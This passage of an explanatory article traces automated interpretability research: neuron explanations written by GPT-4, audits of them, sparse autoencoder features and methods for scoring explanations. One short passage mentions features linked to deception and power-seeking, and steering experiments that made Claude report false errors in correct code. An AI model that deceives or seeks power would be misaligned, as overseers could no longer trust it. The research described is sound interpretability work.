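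OpenAI's method also did not cover what happens after a neuron activates. Someone who wanted to stop GPT-2 capitalising new sentences could not tell from the explanation "active on full stops" whether changing that neuron would help. OpenAI hoped eventually to explain whole circuits, in which neurons and attention heads (the units that make up a model's attention layers) together produce a complex behaviour.

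Finally, the procedure needed a lot of computing. EleutherAI later estimated that earlier methods would cost about $200,000 to explain 1.5 million features of GPT-2, or 13 cents each. At that rate, explaining the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL would cost about $41,000. A large company could afford this, but GPT-2 XL was small even in 2023. Cost proved the easiest of these limits to reduce. EleutherAI estimated that its own pipeline could explain the same 1.5 million features for $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

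OpenAI wrote that it had a long way to go before such techniques could reveal behaviour like dishonesty. Wu told TechCrunch that, if anything, the results showed that GPT-4 was weak at this task.

### Testing the best explanations

In September 2023, Jing Huang, Atticus Geiger and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, published the first detailed outside audit, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They randomly chose 300 of the roughly 1,700 explanations that OpenAI's method had rated most highly, with scores of at least 0.8.

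In their observational test, Huang and colleagues took each explanation literally. If a neuron's explanation is "days of the week", the neuron should have a positive activation on every day of the week and on nothing else. To test the first half of this claim, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that the explanation covers and put each into a sentence, then ran the sentences through GPT-2 XL. They checked the sentences by hand, found over 95 per cent of them valid, and removed the wrong and ambiguous ones. To test the second half, they searched a large collection of text for tokens that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the explanation covered them.

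The explanations had an average precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50. In other words, about a third of the texts that should have activated a neuron did not, and half of the texts that did activate it were outside the explanation. These examples come from their paper:

| Explanation | Active, as predicted | Inactive, although covered | Active, although not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | "Wednesday" | "Thursday" | A sentence about Philadelphia |
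| Four-digit years | "1959" | "2003" | A sentence about improving a website |
| The word "most" and words of comparison | "for most people" | "the most talented artist" | A sentence about hostility |
| Reflexive pronouns | "themselves" | "herself" | A sentence about a doorknob |

Precision and recall combine into a measure called F1, which was 0.56 on average. When Huang and colleagues paired explanations with random neurons, F1 was zero. GPT-4's explanations therefore contained real information about their neurons, but many of their predictions were wrong. Among these 300 explanations, those that OpenAI's method scored higher were not more accurate, and the correlation between that score and F1 was −0.1. All of the scores were between 0.8 and 1, and any relationship would be harder to detect in such a narrow range. Still, a user could not have avoided the errors by choosing only the explanations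 with the very best scores.

Huang and colleagues explained how such errors can coexist with high scores. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the explanation is wrong. The five top-activating excerpts used for scoring would contain "2000", so the error affects the score only if "2001" happens to appear in one of the five random ones. If a share n of all excerpts contain it, the probability is

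1 − (1 − n)⁵ ≈ 5n

For n = 0.001, this is about 0.5 per cent. In 199 cases out of 200, the wrong half of the explanation would go untested, so the score could still be perfect. The Stanford test finds the error because it uses sentences written to contain "2001".

Ambiguous wording was another problem. More than 30 per cent of OpenAI's explanations contain the phrase "related to", such as "mentions of pizza and related food items". It is unclear whether this includes pasta or mozzarella. Another explanation is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which may or may not cover question marks. A person who gave such an explanation could clarify it, but the method offers no way to ask. Huang and colleagues considered a stricter form of English with fixed meanings, but readers would need training to understand it. The researchers suggested that a programming language might then be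 better.

### Testing whether the neurons matter

Their other test was causal. If a neuron represents years, changing its activation should change what GPT-2 does with a year. The researchers give the example prompt "The year after 2023 is", which the model should complete with "2024". They first run the model on the prompt with "2000" in place of "2023" and record the neuron's activation. Then they run the original prompt but replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one. The answer should change to "2001" if the neuron represents the year. If it is still "2024", the neuron does not control the answer.

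OpenAI's own ablation tests, which replaced real activations with simulated ones, had produced modest results. According to Chinese notes on its paper, *大语言模型的解释* ("Explaining Large Language Models"), explanations with a correlation score of 0.9 had average ablation scores of only 0.3 on random text and 0.6 when the text included top-activating excerpts. So even when an explanation predicted most of the variation in a neuron's activations, the variation it missed could greatly affect GPT-2's output.

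Huang and colleagues tested groups of neurons as well as single ones, because several neurons in a layer often have similar explanations. They chose common concepts, including numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, which covered about 80,000 of the explanations. For each concept, they designed tasks that GPT-2 XL could solve perfectly, such as converting miles to kilometres, putting a verb into the past tense or naming a country's capital. They then ranked the neurons in a layer by how confidently GPT-4's explanations linked them to the concept. They swapped the activations of the top 1 per cent, then the top 6 per cent, and so on up to the whole layer.

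On most tasks, neurons chosen by their explanations had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones. Neurons with explanations about numbers did better than random, but still far worse than neurons chosen by a simpler method. For this, the researchers looked for neurons that were most active on the relevant tokens in the test sentences and least active on the others. In the first layer, the top 20 per cent of neurons by this measure accounted for 80 per cent of the causal effect. Activations could therefore identify neurons in that layer that mattered for these concepts, but GPT-4's explanations mostly could not.

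The simpler method had an advantage, since it used activations on the test sentences, while GPT-4 had written its explanations from unrelated excerpts. It also needed many neurons, since twenty per cent of a layer is 1,280. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron changed GPT-2's behaviour in the expected way, and in the middle and later layers they had to intervene on several consecutive layers to see any effect. Part of the failure therefore had nothing to do with GPT-4's writing, because even a perfect description of when one neuron is active would have failed this test if the model spreads the concept over hundreds of neurons.

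### Whether the audit refutes the method

OpenAI's claim about its best explanations covered only top-activating behaviour, whereas the Stanford test by Huang and colleagues counts any activation above zero. In GPT-2, a weighted sum of 0.1 becomes an activation of about 0.05, so the test would count a neuron that peaks at 6 as active even on a token where it reaches only 0.05. An explanation of the peaks will miss many of these weak activations, which probably explains part of the low recall.

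The low threshold does not explain the precision of 0.64, because it makes a predicted activation more likely to count as correct. Even so, more than a third of the predicted activations were wrong. "Days of the week" is a bad description of a neuron that is active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday".

The audit shows that an explanation with a score above 0.8 does not reliably identify all and only the texts that activate a neuron. Nor is such an explanation evidence that the model uses the neuron to handle the concept it names. Huang and colleagues thought the explanations could still help researchers explore hypotheses about a model, and an F1 of 0.56, against zero for random pairs, supports this. A researcher can use the 307,200 explanations as an index, searching them in seconds for neurons that might respond to citations, and then test the candidates properly. But the explanations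 are a poor basis for a safety assessment, which would depend on their being true.

Atkinson and Feucht concluded from the audit that the hard parts of interpretability are mainly conceptual, because researchers do not know which units to explain or what form the explanations should take. Better prompts or models alone would not answer those questions.

### What better prompts changed

In October 2023, Lee and colleagues tested the effect of changing the prompt. OpenAI's prompt puts a number after every token, which makes the text hard for a person to follow. Lee's team suspected this might also hinder the explainer, so they wrote four simpler versions. "Summary" gives the ordinary text followed by a list of the tokens with the highest activations (roughly the top tenth). "Highlight" puts square brackets around these tokens in the text. The other two versions do both, and one of them also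 includes the activation values.

The following results are for neurons whose published explanations scored above 0.35. The ratings are from 1 to 5, by five of the researchers, who did not know which prompt had produced which explanation:

| Prompt | Tokens per prompt | Score, GPT-3.5 | Score, GPT-4 | Rating, GPT-3.5 | Rating, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's original | 2,338 | 0.242 | 0.228 | 3.49 | 4.37 |
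| Summary | 959 | 0.293 | 0.225 | 4.31 | 4.40 |
| Highlight | 886 | 0.260 | 0.224 | 4.05 | 4.27 |
| Highlight and summary | 1,032 | 0.283 | 0.217 | 4.20 | 4.35 |
| With activation values | 1,360 | 0.279 | 0.222 | 3.84 | 4.31 |

With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, all four prompts did better than the original, and the summary did best, raising the average score on neurons chosen at random from the whole model from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4, the prompts made no statistically significant difference overall. On random neurons, the original scored 0.121 and the summary 0.124. GPT-3.5 apparently struggled with the original format, while GPT-4 could already read it, so the format was not what had kept GPT-4's scores low. A clearer prompt saved more than half of the tokens but did not make GPT-4's explanations noticeably better.

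The human ratings were much more favourable than the scores. Researchers rated GPT-4's explanations about 4.3 out of 5 on average, but explanations of neurons from the same group scored only about 0.22. Lee and colleagues used a weaker simulator, which may account for part of this difference. The raters also judged each explanation against activations displayed in OpenAI's online viewer, and an explanation can fit the displayed examples very well while predicting little about the neuron's activations on other text.

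## 2023 to 2025: explaining learned features instead of neurons

Better prompts had barely improved GPT-4's explanations of neurons, so researchers looked for something easier to explain. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, October 2023) described a neuron in a very small language model trained at Anthropic. The neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages web browsers send to websites).

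Anthropic tried to train models whose neurons had one meaning each by allowing only one neuron to be active at a time. This ruled out superposition, because a concept could no longer be a pattern across several neurons, but the neurons still had more than one meaning.

Training a model to predict text can favour a neuron with two meanings even when superposition is impossible. Bricken and colleagues explain why with an imaginary model that has a single neuron, which is either on or off. The model's input is always one of four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model can predict A's token perfectly, but in the other three quarters of cases it can at best give three tokens equal probability. Its average loss, the quantity that training reduces, is then ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B,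 the model can always narrow the options to two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69.

The researchers decided to leave the language model as it was and train a second network to separate the concepts afterwards.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder takes the list of activations that a layer produces on a token, x, and approximates it as a sum of features:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

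Each d is a feature's direction, a list as long as x that assigns a weight to every neuron and has a total length of 1. Each f is the feature's activation on this token, and b is a fixed offset. The first half of the autoencoder calculates the f values from x, using a weighted sum for each feature and setting negative results to zero. The second half adds up the directions. Training adjusts both halves to reduce this loss over a very large number of tokens:

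loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the real activations and the approximation. It keeps the autoencoder from discarding information. Alone, it would achieve little, because an autoencoder with at least as many features as neurons could copy each neuron into its own feature. The second term is the sparsity penalty, which discourages the autoencoder from having many features active at once. The constant λ sets the strength of this penalty.

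Suppose two neurons both have an activation of 5 on the word "car". Using a separate feature for each neuron requires two feature activations of 5, for a penalty of 10λ. A single feature that points halfway between the two neurons reproduces the same activations with a feature activation of 7.07, for a penalty of 7.07λ. If the two neurons are often active together in this way, training will tend to produce the shared feature.

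The loss does not measure meaning. Researchers hope that the most concise description of a layer's activations is also one that people can understand, but they have to test this separately.

The penalty also makes activations too small. With λ = 1, the loss in the car example is lowest when the shared feature has an activation of 6.57 instead of 7.07, because the smaller activation reduces the penalty by more than it increases the error.

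### The first large test, on a one-layer model

Anthropic's small model had one layer with 512 neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion samples of its activations, and mainly studied one with 4,096 features. They excluded 460 of these features from their analysis because the features were either never active in a large sample of text, or were active on less than one token in a million and behaved oddly.

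Adam Jermyn, one of the researchers, then rated features and neurons without knowing which were which. He formed an interpretation of each one and scored it out of 14. The rubric gives up to 3 points for his confidence in the interpretation, 5 for how well the most active tokens fit it, 3 for how well it fits the tokens that the feature makes more likely to come next, and 3 for how specific it is. A consolation point is available when some of those next tokens don't fit. To avoid judging a feature only by its strongest activations, he rated examples from the whole range. In all, he rated 412 groups of examples from 162 features and neurons.

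The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. A zero means that Jermyn could not come up with a hypothesis about the neuron. The gap is too large to be explained by the details of the rubric, but Jermyn was the only scorer and had worked on the project, and the model was far simpler than GPT-2.

To cover more features, the researchers used Anthropic's Claude 2 as both explainer and simulator, much as OpenAI had used GPT-4. Of the 49 examples Claude received for each feature, ten came from the strongest activations and others came from weaker activations or random text. Another ten showed the tokens that most strongly activate the feature, but in other contexts. These helped Claude detect, for example, when a feature responds to "the" only in writing about machine learning. Claude then predicted activations on 60 new examples, also drawn from the full range of activation strengths.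 Its predictions were significantly better for features than for neurons.

Bricken and colleagues also tested whether the explanations fit how features affect the model's output. They gave Claude an explanation and a list of tokens, half of which the feature makes more likely and half random, and asked which ones could plausibly come next. Claude was right 74 per cent of the time for features and 58 per cent for neurons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This is better evidence than the activation scores, because the autoencoder was trained without information about how features affect output.

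A control experiment made the activation scores look less reliable. The researchers shuffled the small model's weights, which destroyed what it had learned, and trained an autoencoder on the result. The scrambled model's median feature got a higher automated score than the real model's. Many of the scrambled model's features were active on a single token, such as "span" or "file", wherever it appeared, which made them trivial to describe and predict. Jermyn still rated the real model's features higher, and the scrambled model scored at chance on the next-token test. An explainer can therefore score well on activations by describing text patterns unrelated to what the model learned.

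The number of features also depends on the size of the autoencoder. In an autoencoder with 512 features, one responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. With 4,096 features, three did. One responded more to letters, one more to digits, and the third to strings that encoded ordinary text, a pattern the researchers found only after decoding them. A larger autoencoder had over a hundred features that mainly responded to "the" in different contexts. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting. They suspect that a smaller autoencoder gives a coarser summary of the same underlying features, in which case there may be no need to find one correct number. Splitting makes an explainer's job harder, because "the word 'the'" would be the wrong explanation for all of those hundred-plus features.

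### Millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

It was unclear whether the method would work on a model that people actually used. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (May 2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They decomposed the list of numbers that the model carries for each token from layer to layer, taken halfway through the model, rather than the activations of neurons. They trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token.

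Some features are very general. The best known responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Russian and Greek, among other languages, and also in pictures, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder only on text. Another responds to mistakes in computer code, such as division by zero or a misspelt variable name in any of three programming languages, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence.

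Claude 3 Opus, a stronger model, did the large-scale labelling and checking. It wrote explanations for 100 random features and 100 random neurons and used them to predict activations. Its predictions were again significantly better for the features. Templeton and colleagues also had Opus rate how well an explanation fits each text that activates a feature, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clean match. For four features they had chosen because they were straightforward, texts with strong activations nearly always matched the explanation, but those with weak activations often did not. The Golden Gate feature, for example, is weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks.

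This rating covers only texts on which the feature is active, so it misses cases where the feature should respond to a text but doesn't. The Stanford audit often found this fault in OpenAI's neuron explanations. The researchers had trouble measuring it at scale, partly because it is hard to generate unbiased samples of text about a concept. They also checked whether the features simply duplicated individual neurons. For 82 per cent of the features tested, no neuron in the earlier layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature.

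OpenAI followed in June 2024 with 16 million features from GPT-4. The researchers included Leo Gao, Gabriel Goh and Jeff Wu, who had all worked on the neuron explanations. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) replaced the sparsity penalty with a rule called TopK, which keeps the k most active features on each token and sets all others to zero. This fixes the number of active features directly and avoids the shrunken activations that the penalty causes. The team also reduced the number of "dead" features, which are never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The share of dead features was 7 per cent in OpenAI's autoencoder and 65 per cent in Anthropic's largest, where about 12 million features remained in use.

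This time OpenAI used a program that describes a feature as a pattern of tokens, instead of testing English explanations. Checking whether an English explanation is too broad requires a lot of text that does not activate the feature, and Gao and colleagues found this extremely expensive with GPT-4 as the simulator. The program takes a text that activates the feature, finds the shortest ending that still does so, and tests which tokens in it can be replaced by a blank. For a feature that responds to "stop" after "don't", the result might be the two-word pattern "don't stop". Such patterns take little computation to test, and some are accurate. One pattern was right in 97 per cent of the cases where it predicted activity and found 56 per cent of the feature's activations. For another, the figures were 6 and 5 per cent. The program can express only simple patterns, so it could not describe a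 feature for something like sarcasm.

The features also leave out much of what GPT-4 does. When Gao and colleagues replaced the real activations with the autoencoder's approximation, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of its training compute. The more common measure compares the damage from the approximation with the damage from setting the activations to zero. By that measure, the same autoencoder preserved 98.2 per cent of GPT-4's performance, but zeroing the activations is so destructive that almost any approximation scores well by comparison. Anthropic had reported 79 per cent on this kind of measure for its one-layer model, and warned that the figure was probably an overestimate.

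More features would help, but Gao and colleagues found that larger subject models need larger autoencoders to reach the same reconstruction error. They also reported that many of the texts that activate GPT-4's features do not yet fit a single meaning. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) called the features "oft-interpretable" and acknowledged that researchers "don't understand how to make sense of the neural activity" in language models.

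### EleutherAI's cheaper tests

Explaining millions of features required cheap ways to write and test explanations. EleutherAI built an open pipeline for this. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) applied it to two open models, Google's Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, read 40 excerpts of 32 tokens for each feature, with the active tokens marked and their activations listed afterwards. At the time, this cost about $200 per million features.

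A typical feature is inactive on nearly all text, so whether it is active matters more than exactly how active it is. Paulo and colleagues therefore switched to a yes-or-no test, measuring how often a scorer model could use an explanation to correctly judge whether the feature was active.

In detection, the scorer classifies whole excerpts by whether they activate the feature, without having to identify the active word. If the explanation is "positions in American football", it should select an excerpt about the tight end of the New England Patriots and reject one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*.

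Fuzzing tests whether an explanation identifies the right words in a text. The scorer reads excerpts with some tokens marked and decides whether every mark is correct. With the same explanation, a mark on "tight end" is correct, but marks on "about" and "men" are wrong, even in a sentence about football coaches.

An explanation can pass one test and fail the other. For example, one feature in Gemma was explained as verbs that connect a subject to further details, usually in formal or descriptive writing. This explanation scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because the scorer recognised marks on "is" as correct, but 0.43 on detection, which is worse than guessing. Almost any English text contains such a verb, so the explanation didn't help identify which texts activate the feature.

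Fuzzing can also be too easy a test. Another explanation, for web addresses that contain a query, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on OpenAI's simulation test. The simulator had to work out which part of the address was active, whereas the fuzzing scorer only had to tell marked addresses from marked words that were not addresses.

Both tests are much cheaper than simulation. These are the estimated costs of scoring 100,000 features on 100 excerpts each:

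| Test | With Llama 3.1 70B | With Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, one prompt per excerpt | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | $18,700 | $219,100 |

Only the token-by-token form worked with the strongest closed models, because their developers did not supply the probabilities the cheaper form needs. Even fuzzing costs over thirty times as much per feature as writing the explanation, though researchers can reduce this cost by using fewer excerpts.

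The cheaper tests, fuzzing and detection, matched human judgements about as well as simulation or better. When people rated 81 explanations, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection. Paulo and colleagues also tried two other tests, one of which uses a small model to turn explanations and excerpts into lists of numbers and then compares them. That test would cost about $50 for 100,000 features, but its correlation with the human ratings was 0.32, so it is better suited to a first sorting.

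### What the cheaper tests found

Features again did better than neurons. The scores below are the median share of correct answers, and guessing would give about 0.5. For the neurons, the researchers counted only the 32 most active on each token, which made them easier to explain:

| What the explanation describes | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, autoencoder with 131,000 features | 0.76 | 0.74 |
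| Gemma 2 9B, autoencoder with 16,000 features | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B, neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, autoencoder with 262,000 features | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, neurons | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Random explanations | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Explanations of Llama's neurons were hardly better than random ones, but even for features in Gemma, the typical explanation scored only about halfway between guessing and a perfect score. Other researchers got nearly the same result with EleutherAI's tests. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports median scores of 0.76 for fuzzing and 0.75 for detection.

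A better explainer did not raise these scores much. On fuzzing, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, reached 0.70, Llama 3.1 70B reached 0.76, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a human each reached 0.75. The prompts had been designed for Llama, which may have held Claude back. The human also did somewhat better than both models on simulation. Still, improving the explainer made less difference than explaining features instead of neurons.

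The choice of examples also affected the quality of explanations. OpenAI had given GPT-4 only the excerpts that activated a neuron most. When Paulo and colleagues did the same with one of Gemma's features, the explainer described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. With examples from the full range of activations, its explanation also covered the feature's response to "buff" and to "Buffy", the television character, and the fuzzing score rose from 0.80 to 0.95. For another feature, the wider selection lowered the score. Given only the strongest examples, the explainer produced an explanation about descriptions of food, which scored 0.89. With weaker examples mixed in, it produced a vague sentence about prepositions and articles, which scored 0.57. Overall, the wider selection was slightly better, with a median fuzzing score of 0.77 against 0.73.

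All these scores depend on which inactive excerpts the scorer has to reject. Paulo and colleagues mostly chose them at random, so a scorer given the explanation "American football" had to distinguish football from recipes and legal notices, but seldom from other sports. They note that many explanations fail when the scorer has to distinguish a feature from its closest neighbours. This is a serious weakness because feature splitting produces many close neighbours in large autoencoders.

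### What activates a feature and what the feature causes

Detection and fuzzing test when a feature is active, which can be hard to relate to what the feature causes. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in one of Gemma's later layers that makes the model produce words about reputation. It activates on texts in which a word about reputation is likely to come next. These texts have no simple theme, so to recognise them an explainer would have to predict text roughly as the subject model does. The feature's effect is easy to describe, but its explanation scored only about 0.6 on detection.

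The simplest way to find a feature's effect is to calculate from the model's weights which tokens its direction makes more likely. This works well in Anthropic's one-layer model because no later layers alter the effect. For example, a feature active on "the" in mathematical writing raises the probability of "denominator", "remainder" and "theorem". In a larger model, dozens of later layers may process the feature before the output, so this calculation captures only its direct effect. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) also offers a weight-based account of features.

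Researchers can also change a feature while the model is running. Templeton and colleagues fixed the Golden Gate feature at ten times its normal maximum, and Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. When they raised the feature for coding mistakes, Claude produced a false error message for correct code. When they lowered it far below zero, Claude responded to faulty code by predicting the output that the corrected program would have given. Another feature is active on functions that add numbers. When the researchers raised it while Claude was reading a function that multiplies 1 by 2, Claude answered 3 and explained that the function returns a sum.

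These results are good evidence that the labels fit the features' effects, because the researchers had written the labels using only the texts that activate the features. However, setting a feature to ten times its maximum puts the model in a state that it never reaches in ordinary use, so the experiment shows what the feature can do but not how much Claude normally relies on it. There is some evidence that Claude does normally rely on the addition feature, which was among the ten features that contributed most when Claude worked through code containing an addition.

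The same caution applies to the features that Anthropic considered relevant to safety, including ones for deception, power-seeking and security flaws in code. Templeton and colleagues warned against inferring too much from the existence of these features, because a model can represent deception without deceiving anyone. For example, a deception feature might be active because Claude is processing a crime novel.

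EleutherAI's intervention scoring turns such experiments into a test that researchers can run on many features. They take a text that ends where the feature first becomes active, then let the subject model write up to eight more tokens, once normally and once with the feature strengthened. An explainer proposes what the feature promotes, based on the tokens whose probability rose most in other texts. A scorer model then reads both continuations and estimates how likely the explanation is after each:

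score = average of [log p(explanation | altered text) − log p(explanation | normal text)]

Suppose the explanation is "fruits and vegetables", and strengthening the feature changes the end of "My favourite food is" from "pizza" to "oranges". If the scorer gives the explanation a probability of 2 per cent after the altered text and 0.5 per cent after the normal one, the difference in log probability is ln 4, or about 1.39. An explanation unrelated to the change would score around zero.

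A very strong intervention could make the model repeat one word regardless of the prompt, which would make almost any feature easy to explain. Paulo and colleagues therefore adjusted each intervention until it shifted the model's next-token probabilities by a set amount, and compared only interventions of equal strength.

They compared features from Gemma with randomly generated ones, and the effects of Gemma's features were clearly easier to explain. Scores were highest in later layers, probably because less processing remains between those layers and the output. In one late layer, features with poor fuzzing scores tended to have slightly better intervention scores. Some features that look meaningless from the texts that activate them can therefore be described by their effects, and a developer who discarded every feature with a low fuzzing score would lose them. The scorer reads only eight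 new tokens, however, so it would miss a feature whose effect appears later in an answer, such as one that influences the conclusion of a long argument.

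## 2025 and 2026: do high scores show that an explanation is true?

Fuzzing and detection take little compute to score explanations, so researchers began to use the scores to compare sparse autoencoders and explainer models. But in both tests, as in OpenAI's simulation, one language model judges what another wrote. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, point out that a high score may come from a good explanation or from the judge's skill at matching patterns.

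An explanation's score depends on whether the feature has a clear meaning, whether the explainer found that meaning, and whether the judge can apply the explanation. Suppose a feature is active on the word "shall" in contracts, and the explainer describes it as "legal obligations". A judge that associates obligations with "shall" will pick the right word, and the explanation will score well, although a person would expect the feature to respond to "must" too. Another judge might pick "must" and give the same explanation a low score.

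### How a vague explanation can score well

The choice of contrast texts, the ones on which the feature is inactive, matters just as much. Take an invented feature that is active only on excerpts about penalty kicks in football, and suppose the explainer describes it as "sport". A detection test uses 20 excerpts that activate the feature and 20 random ones from the web. If one web excerpt in 20 is about sport, the judge correctly accepts all 20 active excerpts and correctly rejects 19 of the others. If the 20 contrast texts are instead about tennis, cricket and other parts of football, the judge accepts everything:

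| Explanation | Accuracy, random contrasts | Accuracy, contrasts about other sport |
|---|---|---|
| "Sport" | 97.5% | 50% |
| "Penalty kicks in football" | 100% | 100% |

With random contrasts, the vague explanation scores almost as well as the exact one. Using equal numbers of active and inactive excerpts also inflates its score. If the feature is active on one excerpt in 1,000, a judge who reads 1,000 ordinary excerpts with the explanation "sport" will select about 50, and the feature will be active on only one of those.

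Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, looked for contrast sentences that closely resemble the ones that activate a feature. These sentences were better at refuting explanations than the usual contrasts, and they exposed biases in existing methods, which tend to produce overly broad explanations.

Even an accurate explanation with a high score may describe nothing that the model learned, as Anthropic's scrambled one-layer model showed. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. For the largest model, the fuzzing scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. As a control, the researchers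 gave every token a new random list of numbers each time it appeared, and the scores were close to what guessing would produce.

The random models' features mostly responded to one or a few tokens, in both early and late layers. In the trained models, features in later layers were less tied to particular tokens.

### FADE: four measures instead of one

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, replaced the single score with four, so that a researcher can see how an explanation fails.

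Clarity measures whether the explanation is precise enough to activate the feature. A language model writes new texts from the explanation, and the researchers compare the resulting activations with those on random text:

clarity = |2P − 1|

Here P is the probability that a written text activates the feature more than a random one does. A clarity of 0 means the two kinds of text are indistinguishable, and a clarity of 0.57 means the written text activates the feature more in 78.5 per cent of pairs.

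Responsiveness uses the same formula on natural text. A language model rates whether each text contains the concept, and P is the probability that a text with the concept activates the feature more than a text without it. Purity uses the same ratings to measure how exclusively the feature's strong activations occur on texts with the concept, so it falls if the feature also responds to something else.

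Faithfulness concerns the feature's effect. The researchers set the feature to various strengths while the subject model continues a text, and a language model judges how often the concept appears:

faithfulness = (R_max − R₀) / (1 − R₀)

R₀ is the share of continuations that contain the concept when the feature is set to zero, and R_max is the highest share at any strength. If the share rises from 10 to 28 per cent, faithfulness is 0.2.

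One feature in the study activates on the expression "under someone's belt", but its explanation is "belt". Responsiveness and purity are high because the natural texts that activate the feature contain the word, but clarity is low because new sentences about belts seldom use the expression. Someone who saw only the first two measures would think the explanation was good.

Puri and colleagues applied the measures to 1,000 randomly chosen neurons or features at a time, all from one layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B. The averages were:

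| What the explanation describes | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| Autoencoder with 16,000 features | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| Autoencoder with 65,000 features | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |

Features scored higher than neurons on purity, as one would expect if features have fewer meanings, but lower on clarity. Puri and colleagues found that many features had explanations that were close to the right concept but not precise enough to activate the feature. The larger autoencoder scored lower on all four measures, perhaps because of feature splitting.

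The faithfulness scores are low throughout, so most explanations did a poor job of predicting what changing a feature would do. The gap between neurons and features is harder to interpret because the researchers changed the two in different ways. They multiplied each neuron's current activation, which has little effect when the neuron is nearly inactive, but set features to multiples of their highest observed activation. The measure also misses neurons that suppress a concept.

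The study directly tested whether high scores identify good explanations. It used explanations of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, written by a model that other researchers had trained on explanations with high simulation scores. For the tenth of neurons with the highest simulation scores, the explanations were only slightly better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and worse than average on purity. The model had been trained to raise simulation scores, and its explanations apparently fell short on qualities that those scores do not measure.

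FADE is still circular, because a language model writes the test sentences and rates the texts. Puri and colleagues mostly used GPT-4o mini. Its ratings matched those of the larger GPT-4o 89 per cent of the time, but two models from the same company could share the same mistakes.

### Testing features without explanations

Researchers can test whether a feature has a consistent meaning without using an explanation. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) showed a judge five short excerpts, four that activate a feature and one that does not, and had the judge pick the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time.

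The two researchers did the task themselves for 105 features of SmolLM2, a small open model, and were right 64 per cent of the time. They scored above 80 per cent on a third of the features and below 30 per cent on only one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on the same features had a rank correlation of 0.83 with theirs. The researchers mostly did somewhat better than the models, which is reassuring because it suggests the models were not relying on patterns that people can't see.

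Across the 105 features, human accuracy correlated more strongly with the older fuzzing scores (0.77) than with the older detection scores (0.48). Detection scores therefore account for less than a quarter of the variation in how consistent a feature looks to people. Fuzzing's advantage may come partly from its format, because both fuzzing and the odd-one-out task display marked tokens.

In another version of the task, all five excerpts activate the feature, but one activates it much more strongly or much more weakly than the rest. If a feature had one meaning and were either on or off, the excerpts would be impossible to tell apart. When one excerpt came from the weakest activations and the other four from the strongest, Llama 3.1 70B picked out the weak one 51 per cent of the time. So weak activations often differ in meaning from strong ones.

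The odd-one-out task also includes easy contrasts, because the fifth excerpt comes from the activating examples of other features, most of which will concern something unrelated. The task also marks random words in that excerpt, which a judge might notice. A feature that passes still has no description that a developer could use. Paulo and Belrose mention a stricter test of descriptions, in which a model runs with activations predicted from explanations instead of the real ones. Their earlier attempt at this had mostly negative results.

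### Scores that need no explanation

Chen examined whether a simple rule could score well without reading the explanation or the text. Most of the evidence comes from fuzzing results that Neuronpedia stored for 500 features of GPT-2 small. Each test has 20 excerpts that activate a feature and five that don't, all with some tokens marked.

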